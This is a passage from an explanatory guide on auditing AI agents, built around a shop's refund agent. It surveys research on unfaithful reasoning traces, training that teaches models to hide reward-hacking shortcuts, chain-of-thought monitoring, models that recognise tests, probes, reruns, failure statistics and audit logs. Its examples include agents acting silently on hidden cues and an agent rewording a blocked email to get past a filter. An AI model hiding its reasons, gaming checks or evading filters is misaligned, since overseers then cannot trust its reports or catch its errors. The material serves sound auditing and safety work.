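Both models are now old. In early 2026, Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and another AI model judged whether the traces from those runs acknowledged the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

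The kind of hint mattered too. The table leaves out a sixth kind, which only changed the order of the answers and rarely influenced a model.

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer was correct | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
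| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for social pressure, which a shop's agent is likely to face. For example, a customer might write "your colleague already agreed to this refund", which is similar to the hint in the first row.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the Anthropic figure. He suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. Judging the same traces in a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. An auditor therefore cannot apply a published rate to the shop's agent.

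The newest measurements are closer to an agent's ordinary work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in August, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the answer took the user's side. Sometimes the information was in the user's message, and sometimes the same words were in the result of a tool call, as they would be if an agent had looked through someone's emails.

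The researchers counted a trace as faithful only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. A passing mention of the preference was not enough. They also ran each scenario without the information, and used only cases in which the model had then taken no firm position. From these they calculated how often a model tailored its answer silently:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces record the decision)

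If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, the other 40% are silent tailoring, which makes up 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool, and silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common then. Silent tailoring was also generally more common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a chain of emails, than when it received a plain summary.

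The shop's agent gets its order records through tools, and many agents read their email that way too. The trace may therefore be most likely to omit the evidence an auditor most wants to see. The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves instead of letting the models choose them, used other AI models to judge the results, and studied changes of opinion rather than actions such as paying a refund.

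An operator can instruct the model to attribute everything to its source, but this did not reliably fix the problem. It narrowed the gap between the two conditions in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, the main reason was that silent tailoring became more common when the preference was in the user's message, which is no improvement for an auditor.

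### When training penalises the reasoning

A supplier's training methods can make traces less informative. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's reasoning text. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not work. Google analysed the run, which was small and not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects reasoning text.

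Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

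If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the traces didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46. The number they did mention would fall, so someone who judged the model by how often its traces discussed shortcuts would have concluded that it was improving.

A model that is penalised for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and training rewards both. The blogger thezvi therefore argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the text they use to detect misbehaviour.

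Developers can also train a production model's reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the program that scored the model. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This does not establish that their traces became less faithful, but it gives auditors reason to ask any supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text of the version under audit. A customer cannot find this out by reading traces, because a trace that omits a reason looks the same as a complete one.

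### Whether an imperfect trace is still evidence

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give reasoning traces. Supporters point out that a trace can be useful without being a complete account of the model's reasoning, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour people worry about. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) supports this. A second model checked a coding agent's work for shortcuts, and did far better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the second model was weaker than the agent.

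Supporters can also cite OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which found that current models have difficulty controlling what their traces contain, even when told someone is monitoring them.

Sceptics reply that a trace may fail when an auditor has little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The experiment by Gema and colleagues also gives the sceptics some support. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored how far each answer had adapted to the user's preference. Given one answer that had adapted and one that had not, it would score the adapted one higher 71% to 73% of the time. Reading the trace as well as the answer improved this by only one or two percentage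 points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

The two sides are partly describing different tasks. Cheating on a programming test usually takes several steps, and a model may need to write them down to carry them out. Leaning towards a user's opinion takes no planning, so it can happen without appearing in the trace. A refund could be either kind. An agent that searched for a loophole in the shop's rules would probably have written about it, while one that gave in to an angry email might not have.

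What a trace mentions can also be stronger evidence than what it omits. Suppose that an email that causes a refund is listed in the trace as the cause 70% of the time, and that an email that does not cause the refund is wrongly listed as the cause 5% of the time. If the auditor starts with even odds that the email was the cause, finding it listed raises the probability to 93% (0.70 ÷ 0.75), while not finding it listed lowers the probability to 24% (0.30 ÷ 1.25).

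If a model's traces include the cause only 25% of the time, the same calculation gives 83% when the trace contains an admission and 44% when it doesn't. An admission is still fairly strong evidence, but the lack of one is almost no evidence either way. Both figures depend on the assumed 5% rate of false admissions. If a model often gives false reasons, its admissions are weak evidence too.

### Rerunning the task with one input changed

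Rerunning the agent avoids the problem of faithfulness because it tests the agent's behavior rather than its stated reasons. The auditor runs the agent several times on the original task, then several times with one input removed. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it examines what the agent would have done without that input. The hint experiments use the same method.

Suppose the auditor suspects that the customer's email led the agent to send the refund. They rebuild the prompt from the shop's records, use the same version of the model, and replace the payment tool with a dummy so that no money moves. The agent tries to send the refund in 18 of 20 runs with the email in context, and in 2 of 20 without it.

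The refund rate is 90% with the email and 10% without it, a difference of 80 percentage points. If the email made no difference, the 20 refunds would be scattered at random over the 40 runs, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 1.9 million tries. The size of the effect is less certain because there were so few runs. Its standard 95% confidence interval is about 52 to 90 percentage points.

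The auditor changed only whether the email was present, so the results are good evidence that the email causes refunds in this setup. They are slightly weaker evidence that the email caused the refund that was actually paid. The agent refunds about 2 times in 20 without the email, so at most about 2 of the 18 refunds made with the email would have happened anyway. The disputed refund could be one of those, but the odds are at least eight to one against it.

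The result does not show which part of the email mattered. It could be a false claim that the parcel was lost, an instruction aimed at the agent, or just the word "refund". To find out, the auditor can delete one sentence at a time or substitute a polite email about delivery times. Substitution is a useful check in any case, because removing the email entirely also shortens the prompt and may leave the agent with nothing to respond to.

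The action may also depend on other inputs. Suppose a note in memory reads "always keep regular customers happy", and the refund rate falls to 10% when the auditor removes either the note or the email. Then the two work together, and it would be a mistake to blame the email alone. To find this out, the auditor has to test all four combinations: both present, only the email, only the note, and neither. The auditor would need the same kind of test for the planted memory instructions that Singapore's IMDA warned about, which look harmless separately.

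Where the rerun starts also affects what it measures. If the auditor restarts the agent from the beginning without the email, the agent may look up different records, and the refund rate will include the effect of those changes. Someone deciding whether to change the agent's rules about email needs this result. Someone asking why the model ignored evidence already in its context needs a rerun that starts just before the refund, with all the earlier tool results fixed, because this isolates the email's effect on the final decision.

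These tests require only black-box access to the model, but the auditor also needs the exact prompt and the ability to change it. A log that records only the refund is not enough. If a vendor hosts the agent, only the vendor may be able to change the prompt. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version, nobody outside the supplier can repeat the test faithfully.

Reruns also don't show who was at fault. The email might have caused the refund because the model ignored a clear rule, because the harness cut the rule from the prompt, or because the rule had an exception that applied. And twenty runs are far too few to learn much about a failure that happens once in ten thousand emails.

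### Probing the model's internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. An auditor with white-box access can record these activations and look for signs of what the model was about to do. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that makes a prediction from the activations.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used probes to study how agents decide to use tools. The researchers, who work at Barclays, tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool. Another predicted whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk. Looking something up generally counted as low risk, while sending a message to an outsider counted as high. Their method had five steps:

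1. They took records of agents working through tasks from an NVIDIA dataset and labelled each step with whether it called for a tool and how risky that tool was.
2. They ran the model on everything it would have seen up to that step, and recorded activations from several layers before it wrote its response.
3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can then try to interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.
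4. They trained the probe to give each feature a weight. The probe multiplies each feature's activity by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability.
5. They tested the probe on steps it had not seen during training.

The probe for tool need was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because about half of the steps needed a tool. The activations clearly contain some information about whether a tool is needed, but the probe was still often wrong.

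The risk probe scored higher, at 90.3% and 88.5%, but almost 89% of the tool calls in the GPT-OSS test were low risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have done nearly as well. A more informative measure is how many high-risk calls the probe identified, which was 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. The probe would be useful for choosing which actions a person should review, but it would miss roughly three in ten of the high-risk ones.

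The features give some clues about what the probe relies on. Several of the strongest features for risk in Gemma relate to passwords and logging in, which makes sense. For tool need, the strongest are labelled with terms such as "numerical values" and "legal and formal language", which might reflect the kinds of request in the dataset more than any decision to use a tool. A language model wrote the labels, so an auditor should check them against the underlying text. Probes that use the raw activations instead of the autoencoder's features were more accurate on the same data, but their weights are harder to interpret.

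To see which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set some of them to zero and ran the probe again. Removing the ten most important features changed the prediction in 4 of 10 test cases for GPT-OSS. For Gemma, removing 200 changed it in only 1 of 10. These results show what the probe depends on, but not that the model itself used those features to choose an action, because the researchers did not change the model while it was generating its response.

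In the refund case, a probe might detect a strong signal of "customer is angry" just before the refund, but the model could have registered the anger and still issued the refund for another reason.

### Tracing a circuit

Anthropic researchers developed circuit tracing in 2025 to work out how a model got from its prompt to its output. It begins with a single choice, such as the model writing the word "refund" in a tool call.

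The researcher first trains a substitute for part of the model. The substitute produces nearly the same results but works through features people can interpret. The researcher runs it on the exact prompt, notes which features become active, and calculates how much each one contributed to the others and to the choice of the word "refund". Removing the weak connections leaves a diagram of the main paths from prompt to output. One path might run from the sentence "your manager approved this" through a feature for authorisation to the refund.

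That diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. The researcher suppresses the authorisation feature while the original model generates its response. If the refund becomes much less likely, and suppressing unrelated features has no such effect, this is evidence that the feature helped cause the refund. The Barclays study lacked this intervention.

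The method takes a lot of work and expertise. The substitute is only an approximation, and a person has to decide what the features mean. Each diagram also explains only one word in response to one prompt, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it does any harm. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining each component separately does not explain the whole agent, because each output changes what the agent sees next. If the agent issued a refund today because of a mistaken note it saved to memory last week, a perfect explanation of the refund would identify the note but would not show why the agent wrote it. The auditor would have to repeat the analysis at that earlier step, or use reruns to find out which steps mattered.

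An operator that runs an open-weight model can use probes and circuit tracing because the weights and activations are on its own machines. It could run a probe before every payment and hold suspicious payments for a person to approve. An outside investigator who has the saved prompt can repeat the analysis on a downloaded copy of the model. The work is easier for GPT-OSS and Gemma because researchers have published sparse autoencoders for them. For a model without any, the investigator would have to train them or use a simpler probe on the raw activations.

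A customer of a closed model can do none of this, because the supplier returns text and keeps the activations. The supplier could run the same tests on request, but it would be investigating its own product, and the customer could not check the result.

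## Estimating how often an agent will fail in rare situations

Once the auditor knows why the shop's agent paid the forbidden €400 refund, the shop can correct the fault. It will then want to know how often the agent might still break the rule. To estimate this, it can run the agent on many test emails, with a dummy tool in place of the payment system, and count the forbidden refunds. If the failure is rare, the count will often be zero, and the shop could wrongly conclude that the agent never breaks the rule.

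### What a clean test proves

An agent that passes 300 tests may never fail, or it may fail occasionally and have been lucky. Statisticians therefore ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent of one another, then:

chance of 300 clean runs = (1 − p)^300

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The test supports no stronger claim. A large retailer whose agent handles 10,000 emails a day could pass the same test and still have about 100 failures a day.

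Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of the upper bound.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

The true rate may be far below the bound. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

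The calculation also assumes that the shop ran the test once. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test, so a shop that repeats the test 20 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one pass to show an auditor. The auditor should ask for every test, including those the shop abandoned. If the shop changed the agent after a failure, only the runs since that change count.

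### Long tasks and failures that cluster

An agent can answer an email in a few steps, but it might need 200 to reconcile a month of orders. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, about 18% of these longer tasks will contain at least one failed step (1 − 0.999^200). To bring that share below 1%, each step would have to fail less than about once in 20,000 times.

This assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before it. But a real agent may notice that a lookup failed and try again, so the task can still succeed after a failed step. A mistake that stays in the prompt can also make later mistakes more likely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites experiments in which faults spread further in longer chains of agents, and in which blind retries repeated the original error.

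When failures cluster, they affect fewer tasks, but each affected task tends to contain several. In the extreme case, where either every step of a task fails or none does, only 0.1% of tasks would be affected instead of 18%. Operators therefore can't reliably calculate a task's failure rate from the failure rate per step, and have to test whole tasks.

Failures can also cluster across tasks. One false note in the agent's memory might affect every email for a week, and a customer who finds a wording that wins refunds might post it online. An average failure rate of 1% could then mean 99 days without failures followed by one on which every refund goes wrong, and a test on any of the first 99 days would miss the problem.

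Repeating the same test emails creates a similar problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how much an agent's scores varied when it repeated the same tasks. For an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model, about 78% of the variation was between tasks and the rest was between runs of the same task. If the shop's emails behaved similarly, a standard correction would give the value of running 30 emails ten times each:

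effective number of runs = 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.78) ≈ 37

With only 37 effective runs, seeing no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 8%, not 1%. The shop would learn more from 300 different emails chosen at random from those it receives.

### Succeeding every time

Running an agent several times on the same email helps measure its consistency. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of emails correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of emails, perhaps those in Maltese, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any email. The shop can send Maltese emails to a person, but it can't predict which emails the second agent will get wrong.

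An average score cannot distinguish these agents, so researchers also use pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. Over five runs, the first agent scores 90% and the second about 59% (0.9^5).

Even the best current models score lower when tested for consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a set of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

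The researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results do not give the failure rate on easy questions in general. They left out tools and harnesses to measure the models alone. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which may be the most practical finding for a shop. An agent that judges damage claims from customers' photographs would need separate tests of its visual perception.

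Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models inside agents. One of their two benchmarks simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The other requires web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times and calculated:

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Five failures also score 1 because the agent behaves the same way each time, so auditors have to read consistency alongside accuracy.

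Consistency was low across all models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned data in an unfamiliar format, but many were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model.

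The results varied between runs even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Small rounding differences and the load on a supplier's servers can still change an answer. An auditor who reruns an email at zero temperature may therefore get a different answer.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and the newest models they tested date from mid-2026. The October results in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* suggest that the problem has persisted. The Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. Consistency also depends on the choice of model. The Sonnet agent's results varied between runs on 46% of a set of 50 tasks, compared with 18% for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-Sol.

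### Why an agent is harder to test than a model

A tester can give a model a fixed list of questions, but an agent changes its surroundings as it works. If it cancels an order at step three, the database will be different at step four. The tester has to restore those surroundings before every run and decide which outcomes count as correct, which is difficult even for specialists. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

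Memory also makes testing harder, because an agent that passes a test today may have different notes tomorrow. Shah and Kathrotia describe a failure they call authority collapse, in which a memory system keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. For example, "The manager approved a refund for this order" might become "refunds are approved". A test that starts with an empty memory cannot reveal this failure, which occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model in the study they cite.

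An agent can also lose the rules that the tester relied on during a long conversation. Many harnesses summarise older parts of a conversation to save space, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which the summaries kept 17% of users' constraints on average. An agent that obeys "never refund without a tracking number" throughout a ten-minute test could therefore lose the rule after an afternoon of work.

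Shah and Kathrotia also cite research in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. Two skills that work well separately may conflict when combined. With ten optional skills, an operator could assemble 1,024 agents, and nobody is likely to test them all.

### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in deployment. A test built on a staged email may contain clues that it is not real, such as an invented company, a suspiciously convenient temptation or a payment tool that replies instantly. A model that recognises the clues may behave better than it would with a real customer. Training could cause this without any intention to deceive on the model's part, by rewarding careful behaviour on prompts that look like tests.

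*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Both found this easier with agents' transcripts than with ordinary chats. The models tested are now old, and recognising a test does not prove that a model acts differently in one.

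If a model acts differently in staged tests than in real use, running more staged tests will not help. An agent that makes forbidden refunds in 2% of real cases but never in staged ones would pass 30,000 staged tests. The shop would then calculate an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate, which is 200 times too low.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks whose results companies report. These benchmarks are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

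An operator can reduce the risk by replaying real emails with the personal details changed, and by making the dummy tools respond as the real ones do. It can then compare the failure rates on the replayed and staged emails. A large difference would suggest that the staged tests are misleading, although the staged emails might also be easier. It is also worth reading the traces for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little, because a model can be influenced by something without mentioning it.

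### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to catch

A test can yield more information if it measures how close each email comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The method estimates, for each query, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest values of p in a small sample of queries to predict the highest value in a much larger sample.

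They first convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

If the 1-in-n most dangerous query has a particular score, the method assumes that, for large n:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

The numbers a and b come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger n. The assumption, which holds for many kinds of data but not all, comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare floods.

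A simplified example with two points shows how the forecast works. The shop tests 1,000 emails, running each many times. An email at the 1-in-100 level of danger causes a forbidden refund in 0.1% of runs, and one at the 1-in-1,000 level does so in 1% of runs. In base-ten logarithms, −log p falls from 3 to 2, or by a third. If the straight line continues, −log p will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of emails, to about 1.33 and then 0.89. The worst email in 10,000 would then cause a forbidden refund in about 4.6% of runs, and the worst in 100,000 in about 13%.

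Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed so badly that the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method still did better than a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the queries, underestimating the danger in 34% of cases compared with 72%.

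They also forecast whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by only 5 percentage points on average, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does with real tools.

The forecast can fail for several reasons:

- The test emails may not resemble future ones. The method accounts for a larger number of emails but not for a new kind, and a fraudster will change tactics after each refusal.
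- The sample may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Because the fit uses only ten scores, a few unusual emails can also distort it.
- The test may produce no failures at all. An email with an estimated probability of zero has no usable score, so the shop would have to run it more often or find more dangerous emails.

Estimating p is also expensive for agents. When the unwanted behaviour is a particular sentence, a tester with access to the model's next-word probabilities can calculate p in one pass. But whether an agent issues a refund may depend on 20 steps and several tool results, so the tester has to estimate p by running the whole task many times. Testing 1,000 emails 1,000 times each takes a million runs. The tester can save money by stopping early on emails that look harmless. Jones and colleagues studied single queries, so an operator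 who applies the method to an agent should check its forecasts against later results before relying on them.

### What outside testers need to see

Customers and regulators have reason to want independent testing, even if the shop is satisfied with its own. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that outside testers with only black-box access will miss too much. Testers with the weights can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and can fine-tune the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, training details and the developer's own test results, to help them decide where to look. To protect trade secrets, they suggested secure facilities, controlled remote access and legal agreements.

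More access alone does not solve the problem of rare failures. Jones and colleagues warn that a systematic search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. A tester who finds a bizarre email that always gets a refund still needs to know how likely a customer is to send something like it. Access to the weights helps testers find failures, and records of real use help them estimate how often those failures occur.

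METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to obtain both kinds of access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces. The exercise examined agents these companies used in their own work.

In October 2026, METR proposed a fuller assessment in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Under "alignment", assessors would study incidents inside the AI company and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems. Under "control", they would ask whether the company's agents could do serious harm without being caught. They would also assess how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. Assessors need incident reports, monitoring records and conversations with staff to answer these questions, because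 they cannot do so by prompting a finished model.

Anthropic announced a step in this direction on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

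These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it did neither.

On 5 November, it became clear that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help competing developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

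A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the central points, though there is some evidence of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models.

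Cotra questions whether anyone is ready to audit these risks. She argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring loss of control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could verify. On this view, publishing the evidence matters more than an assessor's verdict, because it would let other researchers challenge the methods. The objection applies less to the shop's refunds, because the shop can write down the rule, count the breaches and let an outsider repeat the test.

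### Why a supplier's results do not transfer

These assessors study a supplier's models and the agents that the supplier runs itself, so none of them will test the shop's agent. A failure rate applies only to the configuration and tasks it was measured on. The supplier might report one failure in 10,000 tests, but the shop's rate could be higher if a skill has introduced a conflicting instruction, or lower if the harness blocks large payments.

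Bad results from a supplier's tests are more likely than good ones to hold for the deployed agent. If a supplier finds that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in web pages, the shop should assume that its own agent might do so until tests show otherwise. If the supplier finds no such behaviour, the shop has learned only that the model resisted the attacks the supplier tried in its own harness.

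Fine-tuning an open-weight model weakens the link further because it changes the weights. An operator might train the model on old customer emails to improve its tone and accidentally teach it that staff usually grant refunds. The original developer's tests could not have detected this change.

### What an operator can test alone

An operator can build a useful test without special access to the model. The test needs a few hundred past emails, the correct outcome for each, dummy tools and a saved copy of the agent's prompt, skills and memory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores. It also recommends reporting each measure separately, because an agent could score well overall and still have a serious weakness.

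One of its measures is the number of prohibited actions that the agent attempts and the harness blocks. These near misses are useful when actual failures are rare. If an agent requests 40 forbidden refunds in 10,000 runs and the harness blocks them all, the agent has made no bad payments, but its safety depends entirely on the harness blocking those requests.

The operator should run the tests before and after each change and compare the results email by email. For a new model or prompt, the operator should run the full set, since a new model can affect any answer and rewording a prompt can change results by itself. For a new skill, the operator should include unrelated emails to check that the agent does not use the skill where it shouldn't. Memory changes without anyone deciding to update it, so the operator should also test the agent at regular intervals with its current notes.

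*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a statistical test that suits this comparison and counts the tasks that moved in each direction between "always succeeds" and "does not always succeed". Suppose the shop runs 200 emails five times each before and after changing the model. Fourteen emails that the old agent always handled correctly now sometimes go wrong, and four have moved the other way. If the change had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the shop has good reason to delay the new model and read those 14 cases.

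Smaller changes in rare failures take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the shop would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version. For a change from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 runs of each.

How much of this an operator can do depends on where the agent runs. An operator who self-hosts the agent but uses a remote model can copy the whole harness and test it privately, although the supplier may still change the model. If the operator hosts the model too, they can also freeze it and use its next-word probabilities for forecasting. The customer of a vendor-hosted agent may only be able to send it test emails, and may not learn when the vendor has changed something.

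When failures are too rare to measure, the operator can limit the damage they do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which acts alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person checks. The shop might let its agent refund up to €50 and require a person's approval for anything larger. The limit should be in the harness's code, not just in the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness, so they depended entirely on the model following them.

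## Keeping records that can settle what an agent did

Tests and limits make failures rarer, but an agent that answers enough emails will eventually send one that harms somebody. Suppose a customer, Anna, asks the shop where her parcel is, and the agent's reply includes the name and home address of another customer, Ben. The shop's rules let the agent share a customer's details, for instance with someone who has sent that customer a gift, but only after a member of staff approves the exact text. Ben complains. The manager believes somebody approved the email, but the staff all say they never saw it.

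The best evidence would be an audit log, a record of an agent's actions kept so that someone can later check them. The shop's harness kept this one:

| Entry | Time | Event | Details recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Message received | From Anna, about order 5521 |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Order lookup | Query: order 5512. Result: Ben's record |
| 3 | 10:02:20 | Email requested | To Anna, with full text |
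| 4 | 10:02:20 | Email blocked | Rule on other customers' details |
| 5 | 10:02:33 | Email requested | To Anna, with full text |
| 6 | 10:04:02 | Approval | Status: approved |
| 7 | 10:04:03 | Email sent | To Anna |

This is a better log than many agents produce, and it still cannot settle the dispute.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as five items:

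V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is the verdict, either "comply" or "violate". The component or chain of components responsible is r, and σ is the log's protection against tampering. Their five conditions for an agent's records (recoverable actions, lifecycle coverage, checkable policy, attribution and evidence integrity) each supply one item. They argue that a verdict missing any of these items is incomplete or untrustworthy, but they do not formally prove that the list is complete.

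An action is recoverable if the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. Entry 2 is recoverable because it includes the query. Anna asked about order 5521, but the lookup was for order 5512, and the database correctly returned the record for 5512. If the harness had logged only "order lookup", the auditor could not have told this error apart from a database fault. Nian and colleagues measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each one. A log that lists every action but keeps only two of five necessary fields for each would score 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

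Lifecycle coverage means that the log includes every phase of the run, such as retries, approvals, switches to a backup model and handoffs between agents. In Anna's case, entries 3 and 4 show that the harness blocked a first version of the email and that the agent tried again 13 seconds later. Without those entries, the case would look like an ordinary lookup followed by an approved email. Comparing the two versions of the email would show whether the agent had tried to fix the problem or had only reworded the text to get past the filter.

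Gaps in coverage are hard to measure. A log that captures nine phases out of ten might be missing one step or a thousand. A missing approval entry might mean that nobody approved the email or that the harness failed to record the approval. The harness could remove that ambiguity by logging the start and end of each phase, but Nian and colleagues treat the measurement problem as unsolved.

### How one missing field can block a verdict

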